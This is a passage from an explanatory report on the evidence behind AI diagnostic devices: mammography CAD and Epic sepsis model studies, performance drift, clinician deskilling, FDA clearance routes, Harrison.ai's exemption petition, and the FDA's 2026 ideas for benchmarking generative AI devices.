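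The evidence that accuracy fell comes from a statistical model of all 43 clinics, in which the AUC was 0.871 with CAD and 0.919 without it. This comparison is more open to confounding, because the clinics that adopted CAD had younger patients and less experienced radiologists, and the model could adjust only for recorded differences. Those clinics had also recalled unusually few women before adopting CAD, so some of the increase in their recall rate may be regression to the mean. Regression to the mean cannot explain the whole increase, because their recall rate ended up well above that of the clinics that never adopted CAD.

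Lehman and colleagues repeated the study with digital mammograms and more experienced users. Their data covered 625,625 mammograms, read by 271 radiologists between 2003 and 2009.

| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Sensitivity among 107 radiologists who worked both ways | 83.3% | 89.6% |

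Excluding each radiologist's first year with CAD did not change the result, so inexperience with the software does not explain it. After adjustment, the confidence interval for sensitivity includes a gain of at most about one percentage point, far below the eight in the FDA's announcement.

The last row suggests that CAD did harm, but Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this result. Half of these radiologists used CAD for at least 93% of their mammograms, so few cancers were read without it. The radiologists may also have used CAD more for difficult cases. Suppose they catch 90% of easy cancers and 70% of hard ones, and CAD has no effect. If half of the cancers in the CAD group are hard but only a quarter of those in the other group are, sensitivity will be 80% with CAD and 85% without it, and a larger study would make this false difference look more certain.

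### Why the laboratory gains did not appear in clinics

Much of the early evidence came from counting the cancers that the software marked on selected mammograms. A mark helps only if the radiologist acts on it, and in a clinic nearly all marks are false. Lehman and colleagues consider the most optimistic estimate, in which CAD raises sensitivity by a fifth and so finds one more cancer per 1,000 women. To find it, a radiologist would have to pick out one correct mark from 2,000 to 4,000 false ones. This looks much easier on a test set with many cancers.

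Even in laboratories, the gain sometimes came only from a lower threshold for recall. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* describes a test in which 19 radiologists read 120 cases, including 31 cancers that screening had missed. With CAD, they recognised 42.1% of the cancers, compared with 32.2% without it, but they also recalled 23.9% of the healthy women, compared with 16.9%. By the same calculation as before, unaided radiologists who recalled that many healthy women would have recognised about 42% of the cancers. Lehman and colleagues also cite a large reader study of mammograms from the DMIST trial in which CAD did not affect radiologists' interpretations.

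CAD may also have led radiologists to miss some cancers. In another reader study that Lehman and colleagues cite, radiologists were less likely to report certain visible lesions if the software had not marked them. The FDA had approved the program for use after radiologists had completed a first reading without it, which should limit this effect, but neither registry study measured whether radiologists worked in that order. The software was best at marking specks of calcium, which often indicate cancer cells still confined to the milk ducts. Many of these cancers grow slowly, so finding more of them may save few lives.

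A British trial of 31,057 women gave a more favourable result. In *Single Reading with Computer-Aided Detection for Screening Mammography*, Gilbert, Astley and colleagues (2008) compared one reader using CAD with two readers and found virtually the same detection rates. A programme short of radiologists could reasonably value that result. But US clinics mostly added CAD to a single reader, and the trial did not compare a single reader with and without it.

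Today's programs do more than mark spots. In the MASAI trial, for example, the software's score also determined how many radiologists read each mammogram. That trial is much better evidence than there was for CAD when insurers began to pay for it. The failure of older software is therefore a poor guide to how well newer programs detect cancer, but it still shows what can go wrong between a correct mark and a correct decision.

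It also shows that evidence becomes harder to gather once a technology is widely used. By 2012, 83% of the screening mammograms in the registries were digital and read with CAD, which left fewer and fewer to compare them with. In a commentary that MDedge summarises, Fenton argued for ending Medicare payment and for withholding broad investment in new technologies until large studies prove their real-world effectiveness. But Fenton and colleagues estimated that a study would have needed about 750,000 mammograms to have enough power to measure CAD's effect on sensitivity, and few technologies reach that scale before insurers pay for them. Insurers could instead pay for a new technology only at clinics that report their results to a registry, and choose at random which clinics start first.

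### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, a large US supplier of health record software, released a program in 2018 that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. Researchers at Michigan's university hospital tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. At the threshold they examined, the model raised alerts for 18% of patients yet missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess eight of them to find one case.

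The two figures differ mainly because they measure different things. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset by the clinician's response, such as an order for antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as an input. If a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics, the score may rise just after noon, and a careless evaluator will credit the model with a case the doctor had already found. The Michigan team excluded scores generated after the clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition of sepsis that meant little to hospitals or patients.

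Epic (2021) responded by citing an independent study in which its warning system led to faster antibiotics and better patient outcomes. Both findings can be true, because even a weak predictor may help if it prompts staff to check on patients they would otherwise have left waiting. But a benefit at one hospital may not carry over to another. Outside tests of the first model gave AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

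Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022 and adopted the international consensus definition of sepsis, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022). The new version also lets each hospital tune the model on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 visits and stays at four health systems, while the old version ran silently in the background. The new version had AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

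This is a clear improvement, but one hospital still could not rely on another's results. Catching 60% of sepsis cases required an alert threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory in Georgia. Between 74% and 87% of the patients flagged at those thresholds did not have sepsis. The figures also exclude patients who developed sepsis in the first hour, before a blood count was available. At Michigan these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases, so the model gave a usable warning for only about 42% of cases. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original version.

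A model in use can also distort its own evaluation. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had ordered antibiotics and a culture. An alert may prompt those orders, which would make the model seem more accurate than it is. The recorded rate of sepsis did not change when the new version came into use, which suggests that this effect was small. An alert can also make the model seem less accurate, because if it leads to treatment that prevents sepsis, it will count as a false alarm.

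### Drift

Drift is a change in a system's performance after deployment. Its causes include new kinds of patients, new scanners, new treatment habits and new diseases, according to *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025). Sometimes only the mix of cases changes, as when flu becomes more common in winter. At other times the same findings come to mean something different, which researchers call concept drift. For example, if doctors start testing everyone for a condition instead of only the sickest patients, a test order no longer indicates much about how sick a patient is. Performance can also change when the developer of a hosted language model replaces it.

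Drift is hard to detect when positive cases are few and the correct answers come late. Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 women a year, 50 of whom have cancer, and its software has a sensitivity of 90%. The margin of error on a year of results would be about eight points, so they would barely reveal a fall to 80%. The clinic would then have to wait another year or two for the missed cancers to come to light.

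For some systems, the correct answers may never become available. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* points out that once software clears X-rays by itself, a hospital can no longer find the software's errors by comparing its results with a radiologist's report. The article suggests having radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that the software called normal. This works well for common errors, but rare ones require a large sample. If one in 1,000 of the cleared X-rays shows a serious disease, radiologists would have to read about 3,000 for a 95% chance of finding at least one such case.

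In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four AI systems in one large healthcare organisation. Nobody retrained them or changed their thresholds during the study, so any change in performance came from their surroundings. None maintained its validation performance, and calibration usually worsened first. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 20% of the patients it gives a 20% risk have the condition. A model can lose calibration and still rank patients correctly by risk. Its AUC then stays high, but a fixed alert threshold flags too many patients or too few.

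The decline was more closely linked to changes in how staff recorded and delivered data than to changes in the patients. Missing or late inputs gave warning before outcomes were available. Four anonymous systems are too few to show how common drift is or how fast it happens, and Kopanitsa measured associations rather than causes. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a broader study that found declining performance in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset, but notes that these combinations came from several fields and that the figure does not mean 91% of medical tools will get worse.

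Some failures can be detected without clinical follow-up. The Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, runs 17 of its own imaging algorithms and counts how often each is used. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) report in *State of the AI* that two of the counts fell to zero. In one case, staff had renamed a type of scan, so the system no longer sent those scans to the algorithm. In the other, a change to the computer systems had disconnected the algorithm. The counts revealed both failures, but would not have revealed wrong answers from an algorithm that was still running.

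### Loss of skill

Clinicians may change as well. In a 2025 study of colonoscopy, Budzyń and colleagues examined whether doctors who get used to AI do worse without it. At four Polish centres, 19 experienced doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 unaided examinations in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of 648 unaided examinations in the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion* gives the 95% confidence interval for the drop as 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

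Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes at the same time. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the season may have affected the results. A comparison group of centres without AI would have helped to rule out these explanations.

A Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

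| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, but their later rate did not differ significantly from their starting rate once the analysis allowed for differences between doctors. The unadjusted later rate of 36.3% overstates any lasting improvement because the three doctors with the lowest starting rates did only 56 of the 476 later examinations. For the experienced doctors, who are more like those in Poland, the confidence interval still includes a fall to about 23%. The Norwegian study therefore makes a loss as large as the Polish one less likely, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one.

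The studies also differ in what they tested. The Norwegian doctors lost access to AI altogether, whereas the Polish doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others, and may have been less thorough on the days without it. To settle the question, researchers could randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year and then compare how well both groups do without it.

### Recalls and incident reports

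The FDA had authorised 950 AI devices by August 2024, according to *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*. When a device malfunctions or may have harmed a patient, its maker must file a report, which can go into the agency's MAUDE database. A serious fault can lead to a recall. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* groups the causes makers gave for recalls, which include wrong diagnoses or measurements and delays or losses of function.

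These records can reveal a fault that no study looked for, but they are a poor measure of how often devices fail, because nobody knows how many errors go unreported or how many patients each device has served. Ten reports about a program that has read a million scans may be less worrying than two about one that has read a thousand. Under-reporting is probably worst for diagnostic errors. A crash is obvious, but when software misses a tumour, the doctor may never connect a diagnosis two years later with the software. The problems with CAD and the Epic model became clear when researchers compared the software's results with what had happened to patients.

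Recall counts have a similar weakness. A device that few hospitals use will produce few complaints however bad it is, so the absence of a recall is weak evidence of safety. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* suggests that devices without published evidence may be more likely to leave the market, and cites a review that found public reports of clinical performance studies for only half of AI devices.

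### Observation compared with trials

Only observational studies can follow a device through years of ordinary use, including use by hurried staff and on patients whom a trial would have excluded. They can also include enough people to study rare harms or deaths from breast cancer, since a national registry could cover millions of women. A trial of one version cannot show what happens after the next update, or after a hospital renames its scans.

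Observational studies are much weaker at showing that the device caused a result. Hospitals that choose to buy a device usually differ from those that do not, and more data reduces random error but not this confounding. A randomised trial removes that confounding for the patients, users and device version it covers.

A hospital that already uses mammography software could switch it off on a few randomly chosen days each month. Comparing results on those days with results on the rest would show whether the software still helps, and tracking the radiologists' unaided performance from year to year would show whether they are losing their skills. If the software does help, patients on the unaided days would get slightly worse care, so the hospital should keep those days few, record the first radiologist's result, and then have a second radiologist read the same mammograms.

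## What regulators require of AI diagnostic devices

Hospitals can study a device in routine use only after a regulator has allowed its sale. The regulator usually makes that decision with much less evidence than a trial like MASAI provides. In the US, the FDA decides, and the evidence it requires depends on how new and risky the device is and what it does in the clinic.

### Three routes to the US market

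FDA's *Medical Devices; Exemption from Premarket Notification* (2025) describes the three classes of medical devices under US law. Class I devices need only general controls, such as registering the product. Class II devices must also meet special controls, which are requirements the FDA writes for one type of device. Class III is for higher-risk devices that these controls cannot make reasonably safe and effective.

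Most AI devices are in class II and reach the market through 510(k) clearance. The maker must show that its device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a similar device already legally on sale. If there is no predicate, the law automatically puts a new device in class III, even if its risk is modest.

The De Novo route exists to correct this. Viz.ai used it for ContaCT, a program that alerts clinicians to urgent scans. The company applied in September 2017, and in February 2018 the FDA put ContaCT in class II and wrote special controls for all software of that type, according to FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020). Later makers of such software could name ContaCT as their predicate and use the 510(k) route.

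The third route, premarket approval, is for class III devices and requires evidence that the device itself is safe and effective. ImageChecker, the mammography program from 1998, came to market this way. According to *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, of 691 AI devices that the FDA authorised up to 2023, 668 came through 510(k), 20 through De Novo and only three through premarket approval.

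A maker can sometimes show equivalence without testing its device on any patient data. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* reports that 22.8% of the devices it covered had no clinical testing and were cleared based on their similarity to a predicate. Another 68.6% had only a retrospective analysis, and 8.6% had a formal clinical trial.

### Different evidence for different roles

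Within class II, the special controls tie the evidence to the device's role.

| Role | What the maker must show | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | That the software provides effective triage | Standalone accuracy and time to notification |
| Detection | That readers perform better with the device | A reader study |
| Diagnosis, with a clinician deciding | That readers perform better with the device | A reader study |
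| Autonomous diagnosis, as with IDx-DR | That the device is accurate by itself | A prospective study in clinics |

FDA's *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020) contains the full text of section 892.2070, the federal rule for detection software. The maker must show that the device improves reader performance in the intended population when clinicians follow the instructions. The maker must also specify its test methods in advance and report the software's standalone performance. The label must explain how to read with the device and when it may fail, such as on poor images. The eCFR contains the same reader-performance requirement for software that helps with diagnosis.

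The rule sets no minimum improvement, so a small gain could be enough. It requires enough cases from important groups, such as patients with other diseases or scans from different machines, to calculate a confidence interval for each group, but does not specify how narrow the interval must be. With 20 cancers in a group and a sensitivity of 90%, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points, which could hide a serious weakness.

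Triage software is meant to save time, but according to RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence-based Software*, makers mostly test it by itself, measuring its accuracy and how quickly it sends a notification. These tests don't show whether the software saves time, because a prompt alert saves none if nobody opens the scan. Alerts can also delay other patients, a risk the FDA lists in the rule. Suppose 20 of 1,000 scans are urgent and the software has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. It will flag 18 urgent scans and 98 that are not urgent, and the two urgent scans it misses may wait behind some of those 98.

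No rule for these class II types requires evidence that patients live longer or better. When the FDA moved detection software for mammograms and some other images from class III to class II in 2020, it declined a commenter's request to make manufacturers collect data after sale. The FDA replied that it had seen no sign in nearly 20 years that such studies were necessary, and that it had received no reports of problems with these devices in the past ten years. But doctors probably report few diagnostic errors, and Lehman and colleagues had already found no benefit from mammography CAD.

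### Predetermined change control plans

Clearance applies to the device as tested, but makers of AI software often want to retrain it. A significant change normally requires a new submission, but a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets the FDA authorise certain changes in advance, on any of the three routes. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan include a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. The protocol covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and how updates reach users.

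Suppose the maker of a mammography program expects hospitals to buy two new models of scanner. In its plan, the maker could commit to retraining the program on images from those scanners, testing it on a separate set of images, and releasing the new version only if sensitivity and specificity are both within two percentage points of the original's. If the new version meets that standard, the maker can release it without asking the FDA again. Otherwise, hospitals keep the old one.

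The plan should cover only a limited number of specific changes, as Baumhardt (2025) points out in *Small Change*. Anything outside it still needs a new submission, according to Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. If our imaginary maker wanted the program to look for heart disease as well, it would have to make a new submission to the FDA.

PCCPs are a good answer to the complaint that trials are too slow for AI, because the maker commits to a test before it knows the result. Their weakness is that the maker runs the test itself. In a letter to the FDA, the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2026) argues that self-monitoring may miss problems in departments that run several companies' programs at once. It wants the plans to be mandatory, with a way for radiologists to report poor performance directly to the FDA.

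### How many devices have been through a trial?

*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) examined every AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. The researchers ran an automated search of the PubMed database for studies of patient outcomes. They also collected trial registration numbers from the FDA's summary pages and looked for publications from those trials.

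| Evidence found | Devices | Share of all devices |
|---|---|---|
| Link to a registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted on the trial register | 12 | 0.9% |
| Peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| Patient outcome as the main endpoint | 3 | 0.2% |

A patient outcome here means a result such as death, stroke or quality of life. In 28 of the 34 trials, the main endpoint was accuracy or another indirect measure. Companies sponsored 32 of the trials, and 25 trials had fewer than 500 participants. Of the 1,059 radiology devices, only three had a linked trial.

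These figures include only the trials that the team could link to a device, and others certainly exist. The team took registration numbers only from FDA summary pages, some of which it could not open in full. A page written at clearance is also unlikely to mention a trial that began later. *Benefit-Risk Reporting* instead recorded what kind of study each device's summary described. It found prospective data for 53 of the 691 devices authorised up to 2023, or about 8%, which is more than the 34 trials that Abulibdeh and colleagues found among twice as many devices. Abulibdeh's team classified four of those 34 trials as retrospective, leaving 30 prospective trials.

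The study had no comparison group of devices without AI, so it cannot show whether AI devices are tested less than others. Not every device needs a trial of its effect on outcomes such as deaths, because some only sharpen an image or measure an organ. But even if the team missed nine out of every ten outcome studies, only about 2% of the devices would have such a study.

### What clearance is meant to show

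A reasonable defence of the FDA is that clearance establishes only that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, which is a narrower matter than whether it benefits patients. Cajas Ordóñez makes this point in AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, saying that "Clearance is the beginning of due diligence, not the end." The research team also notes that the FDA receives information the public cannot see, so a lack of public evidence does not prove poor oversight.

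A diagnostic device also affects patients only through the decisions that follow. If a program finds more cancers but the local hospital has no surgeon, an outcome trial would record a failure that the program did not cause. Outcome trials can also require very large numbers of patients. Abulibdeh and colleagues propose three stages of evidence: tests on diverse past data before clearance, a prospective study of at least 500 patients around the time of clearance, and afterwards a trial of at least 2,000 patients with outcomes as the endpoint. Two thousand patients might be enough for a device used on stroke patients, but would be far too few in breast screening. At the rate in MASAI's control group, 2,000 women would have only three or four interval cancers, and even fewer deaths.

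The defence works only if somebody else asks the broader question before a device is widely adopted. Insurers could ask it, but Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that they often pay for cleared devices whatever the outcome evidence. Medicare paid for mammography CAD in this way. A hospital can do some checking itself. Cajas Ordóñez suggests asking the vendor for the trial's registration number and main endpoint, and asking whether the patients resembled the hospital's own and who was excluded. For example, 42% of cardiovascular trials excluded pregnant patients.

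### Harrison.ai's petition

In October 2025, the Australian company Harrison.ai asked the FDA to stop reviewing many new radiology products before sale, which set off a public dispute over how much the agency should check. The US government had made a similar proposal in January 2021, to drop the 510(k) requirement for a wide range of radiology software, but the next administration abandoned it after radiology societies objected, as AuntMinnie's *Biden administration nixes FDA plan to lift reviews of AI software* describes.

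Harrison.ai's version covered triage, detection and diagnostic software, but only from companies that already had a clearance. A new triage product required an earlier clearance for triage software, while a new detection or diagnostic product required one for any detection or diagnostic software. A company with a cleared program for finding lung nodules could therefore have sold a new one for diagnosing breast cancer without an FDA review.

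In return, the company would have to monitor the product's performance after sale, let users export the AI's results, put the instructions inside the software, and supply only sites that have a training programme. The special controls would stay in force, so the maker of a detection program would still need evidence that its program improved readers' performance. But the FDA would no longer examine that evidence before the product went on sale.

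By law, a petition of this kind counts as granted if the FDA does not answer within 180 days. Harrison.ai filed on 22 October, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*, so the deadline was about 20 April 2026.

### The case for the exemption

Harrison.ai writes in *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* that the US could be short of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033, and that AI assists with only about 1% of the country's diagnostic radiology work. A chest X-ray taken at night in a rural hospital may go unread for a long time. Radiologists in other countries can use programs that look for more than 100 findings at once, but US makers have to bring findings to market a few at a time. Harrison.ai has nine US clearances covering 13 uses. According to AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*, the petition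 argued that companies often cut down their products for the American market.

Delaying these products does harm if they work. A separate reader study for each of 100 findings would be very expensive, and makers would struggle to collect enough cases of the rarest findings. Yet a program that detects many findings also needs testing as a whole. If it has a specificity of 99% for each of 100 findings and its errors are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm on 63% of healthy X-rays. Neither separate clearances for each finding nor an exemption would reveal this.

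### Objections from radiologists and patient advocates

RSNA opposed the petition. It warned that radiology software can fail silently, by missing a finding or misplacing an urgent scan in the queue. It also argued that one product's good performance does not guarantee another's, because mammograms, lung scans and brain scans look different and come from different patients.

The American College of Radiology (2026) took a more conditional position. Its members worried that the exemption would shift the work of checking devices to radiology practices, which are not paid for it and often lack the staff. The exemption would also end the public summaries that the FDA publishes with each clearance, which are buyers' main source of information. If the FDA granted the petition, the College wanted a public description of each device and a requirement that makers and hospitals take part in an independent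 national registry.

From the patients' side, the National Center for Health Research argued in its *NCHR Written Comment on Exempting AI and Computer-Assisted Medical Devices* (2026) that accuracy does not amount to clinical benefit, and gave mammography CAD as an example. It wanted any exemption limited to clearly low-risk tools. One of the FDA's criteria for exemptions is that users can readily detect a harmful change in a device through routine testing. The center objected to this criterion, arguing that too many patients could be harmed before testing revealed the problem.

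The College was closer to Harrison.ai than to the other critics in suggesting that the FDA could accept standalone accuracy, instead of evidence that readers improve, for devices used only by qualified specialists. Harrison.ai supports a similar proposal from the public comments because clinicians routinely check the AI's output. Mammography CAD failed in ordinary practice even though its users were qualified radiologists, which is a strong argument against this. The proposal depends on clinicians checking the output well, which a reader study measures.

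### The FDA's refusal

The FDA refused the petition in a 16-page letter on 1 April 2026. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* gives the fullest account of the letter.

Its first reason was that a clearance is a finding about one device and does not show that the company is good at developing such devices or will use the same methods next time. Each new use calls for different clinical expertise, test cases and ways of establishing the right answer. Detection and diagnosis also need different tests, because a detection program has to find a suspicious area, while a diagnostic program may only have to score an area the radiologist has already picked out.

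To support this, the FDA looked at all the devices it had cleared under one product code for radiology software over several years. It had put every submission on hold, in each case partly because of problems with the performance testing or its results. Many of the companies already had a clearance for similar software.

The FDA also rejected the claim that radiologists would readily notice if a change made a device worse. When a program marks a spot on a mammogram, the radiologist often cannot tell whether the mark is right without a biopsy, and may learn the correct answer only after a wrong diagnosis has done harm. Finally, the petition would have let each company judge its product's risks and design its own monitoring plan, which the FDA would have had no means to evaluate. Al-Faruque (2026), in *This Week at FDA*, reports that the agency considered the exemption both against the public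 interest and beyond what the law allowed.

Both sides use the figure about holds. Harrison.ai says that if every submission falls short, including those from experienced companies, the standard should be reconsidered. It describes the figure as covering all submissions filed, but by Carey's account it covers only those that the FDA later cleared, so all of these companies eventually satisfied the FDA. The figure doesn't show whether most did so by correcting a faulty study or program, in which case the review protected patients, or mainly by supplying missing paperwork, in which case Harrison.ai has a point. The company wants the FDA to record how often its feedback leads makers to remove findings or narrow a product's use, and such records would help settle the matter.

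Even without them, the figure is hard to reconcile with the petition's main assumption that an earlier clearance shows a company can be trusted to test its next product. Under this product code, many companies that already had a clearance still submitted tests that the FDA found deficient.

The FDA suggested that companies use PCCPs to achieve some of what the petition sought. Harrison.ai welcomed the suggestion but said it would not solve the main problem. Harrison.ai is right about new products, since a PCCP covers planned changes to an existing device. A maker could reasonably ask for a compromise, such as one reader study covering a group of related findings, and the FDA offers meetings to discuss study designs before a company submits.

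### Europe and the UK

The EU has no general route to market equivalent to the 510(k) comparison. Under its Medical Device Regulation, each maker must produce a clinical evaluation of its own device, which may draw on published studies, new research or data from an equivalent device. Private organisations called notified bodies check the evaluation for all but the lowest-risk devices, and makers generally have to keep collecting clinical data after sale. In that respect the EU is stricter than the FDA was with detection software in 2020. But the regulation has no rule like section 892.2070 requiring such software to improve readers' performance, which may be one reason programs that detect many kinds of findings reached European hospitals sooner.

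The EU's AI Act will add duties for high-risk systems, including on data quality, record keeping and human oversight, but no duty to show that patients benefit. An amendment has postponed these duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

In the UK, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) decides whether a device may be sold, and it accepts many devices based on their EU certification. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) then advises the health service on whether a product is worth using, based on patients' health and cost, the top two of Fryback and Thornbury's levels. A device can be on sale without NICE recommending it. In 2023, several AI programs for reading chest X-rays were already on sale in the UK when NICE called for more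 research before the health service used them to look for lung cancer in patients referred by their family doctor.

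## The FDA's 2026 ideas for testing generative AI devices

The evidence rules described so far suit software with a narrow task. A mammography program receives one kind of image and returns marks or a score, so its maker can collect typical images and count the errors. Generative AI, which produces new text or images in response to a request, is harder to test. On 18 August 2026 the FDA asked for public comment on how it might evaluate medical devices that use generative AI, with responses due by 19 October. Its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, contains 26 questions. The paper is neither guidance nor policy. It sets no expectations for the evidence in future submissions, and it leaves open whether the agency has the legal power to do what it describes.

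### Why open-ended answers are hard to test

The FDA concedes that "it may be unreasonable to evaluate every conceivable input", in a passage quoted in Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026). A tester could try all 1,024 possible sets of answers to a form with ten yes-or-no questions, but a 20-word message drawn from a vocabulary of 1,000 words has 10<sup>60</sup> possible versions. Most are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to test.

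The same message can also get different answers. Suppose a device gives dangerous advice in 5% of its replies to a particular question. A tester who asks once will probably notice nothing wrong. Asking ten times gives a 40% chance of seeing the problem, and asking about 60 times gives a 95% chance.

Finally, many makers build their devices on a foundation model, a general-purpose model that another company trained and may keep changing. An update could change a device's advice without any action by the device maker. A change control plan is little help with changes the maker cannot foresee, so the FDA asks how makers should detect them. It mentions technical controls and contracts with the model's developer, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

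The FDA also suggests a voluntary master file, through which the developer of a foundation model could give the agency confidential information, such as where the training data came from and how the model fails on medical tasks. A lawyer interviewed by MedTech Dive compares this with drug regulation, where the FDA may need to know what is in a gel capsule but the capsule's manufacturer does not want to share the recipe. A master file would not authorise the model for any medical use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). The FDA acknowledges in its paper that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" such information.

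### Two axes of risk

The FDA's discussion paper places each function of a device on a grid. One axis is how independently the function acts. The levels, from least to most independent, are giving information, directing the user towards an action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. The other axis is how much harm relying on a wrong output could cause. The examples below come from Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the fullest public account of the paper.

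| What the software does | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Gives advice | Suggests hydrocortisone for a poison ivy rash | Advises whether chest pain needs emergency care |
| Acts alone | Prescribes an antibiotic for a confirmed strep infection | Starts the orders for a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke |

Software that only gives advice can therefore carry a high risk. The FDA would not consider advice less directive because it added "talk to your doctor". The risk may also be higher when the user is a patient, who is less able than a doctor to recognise a bad answer. A chat that begins with general information can drift into telling the patient what to do, so the FDA would assess realistic conversations instead of single replies. It would also count needless alarm as a harm. If 20 of every 1,000 users have an emergency, a chatbot that sends everyone to hospital misses no emergencies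 but sends 980 people there unnecessarily.

The grid is a sensible way to sort devices, but a maker cannot yet use it to plan a study. Covington notes that the paper does not settle which functions count as medical devices, how much evidence each position on the grid requires, or how the positions map to the three existing device classes.

### Ten things to benchmark

Before sale, a device would first go through benchmarking, which here means standardised testing without patients. The FDA would want makers to test the finished product, including its prompts, safeguards and user interface, because a foundation model's scores do not show how a product built on it behaves. Innolitics lists ten elements, and a maker would choose the ones that fit the device's use and risk.

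| Group | Element | What testers would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising danger | Escalating in time, neither too rarely nor too often |
| Safety | Staying within scope | Resisting manipulation without refusing proper requests |
| Safety | Handling uncertainty | False confidence about disputed or outdated facts |
| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions, special groups of patients |
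| Clinical proficiency | Gathering information | Useful follow-up questions, no rush to a diagnosis |
| Clinical proficiency | Calculation | Doses by weight or kidney function, unit conversions |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Clear language, empathy, no encouragement to over-rely on the device |
| Generalizability | Consistency | The same advice after repeated runs or rewording |
| Generalizability | Subgroups | Performance across accents, dialects and reading levels |
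| Agents only | Multi-step tasks | Noticing a tool's errors, asking a human before irreversible steps |

The list covers several weaknesses that ordinary medical benchmarks miss, such as unstable answers and misplaced confidence. But each element would need its own pass mark, because a device that scores 99% on nine elements and 50% on recognising danger still averages 94%.

Innolitics favours a common test for all devices, which would let reviewers compare scores across submissions. But companies would then train their devices for it. Keeping the questions secret may not prevent this, because Asadi and colleagues' text-only model beat radiologists on secret X-ray questions after training on public questions of the same type. According to the law firm WSGR, the FDA recognises in its paper that public benchmarks suffer from contamination and saturation, and asks whether independent organisations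 could keep hidden datasets and run parts of the tests. Those organisations would also have to vary the style and source of the questions.

The FDA wants whoever grades the answers to be independent of both the device maker and the model's developer, and would apply the same condition to a language model used as a judge. Innolitics, which sells this kind of testing, welcomes using a model this way because human graders are expensive. A company could have people grade 1,000 of 10,000 reports and use those to prepare a model that grades the rest.

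An AI judge and a device can make the same mistakes even if they come from different companies. Most of the systems in ClinEdge came from different companies, yet they often chose the same wrong option. An audit of the judge can also be too easy to pass. Innolitics has proposed checking an AI judge against acceptance rates above 95%. But if 1% of a device's answers are dangerous, a judge that approved all of them and graded the rest correctly would still agree with human graders 99% of the time. The audit should therefore include enough dangerous answers to estimate what share the judge catches, and report that share separately.

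### Clinical confirmation

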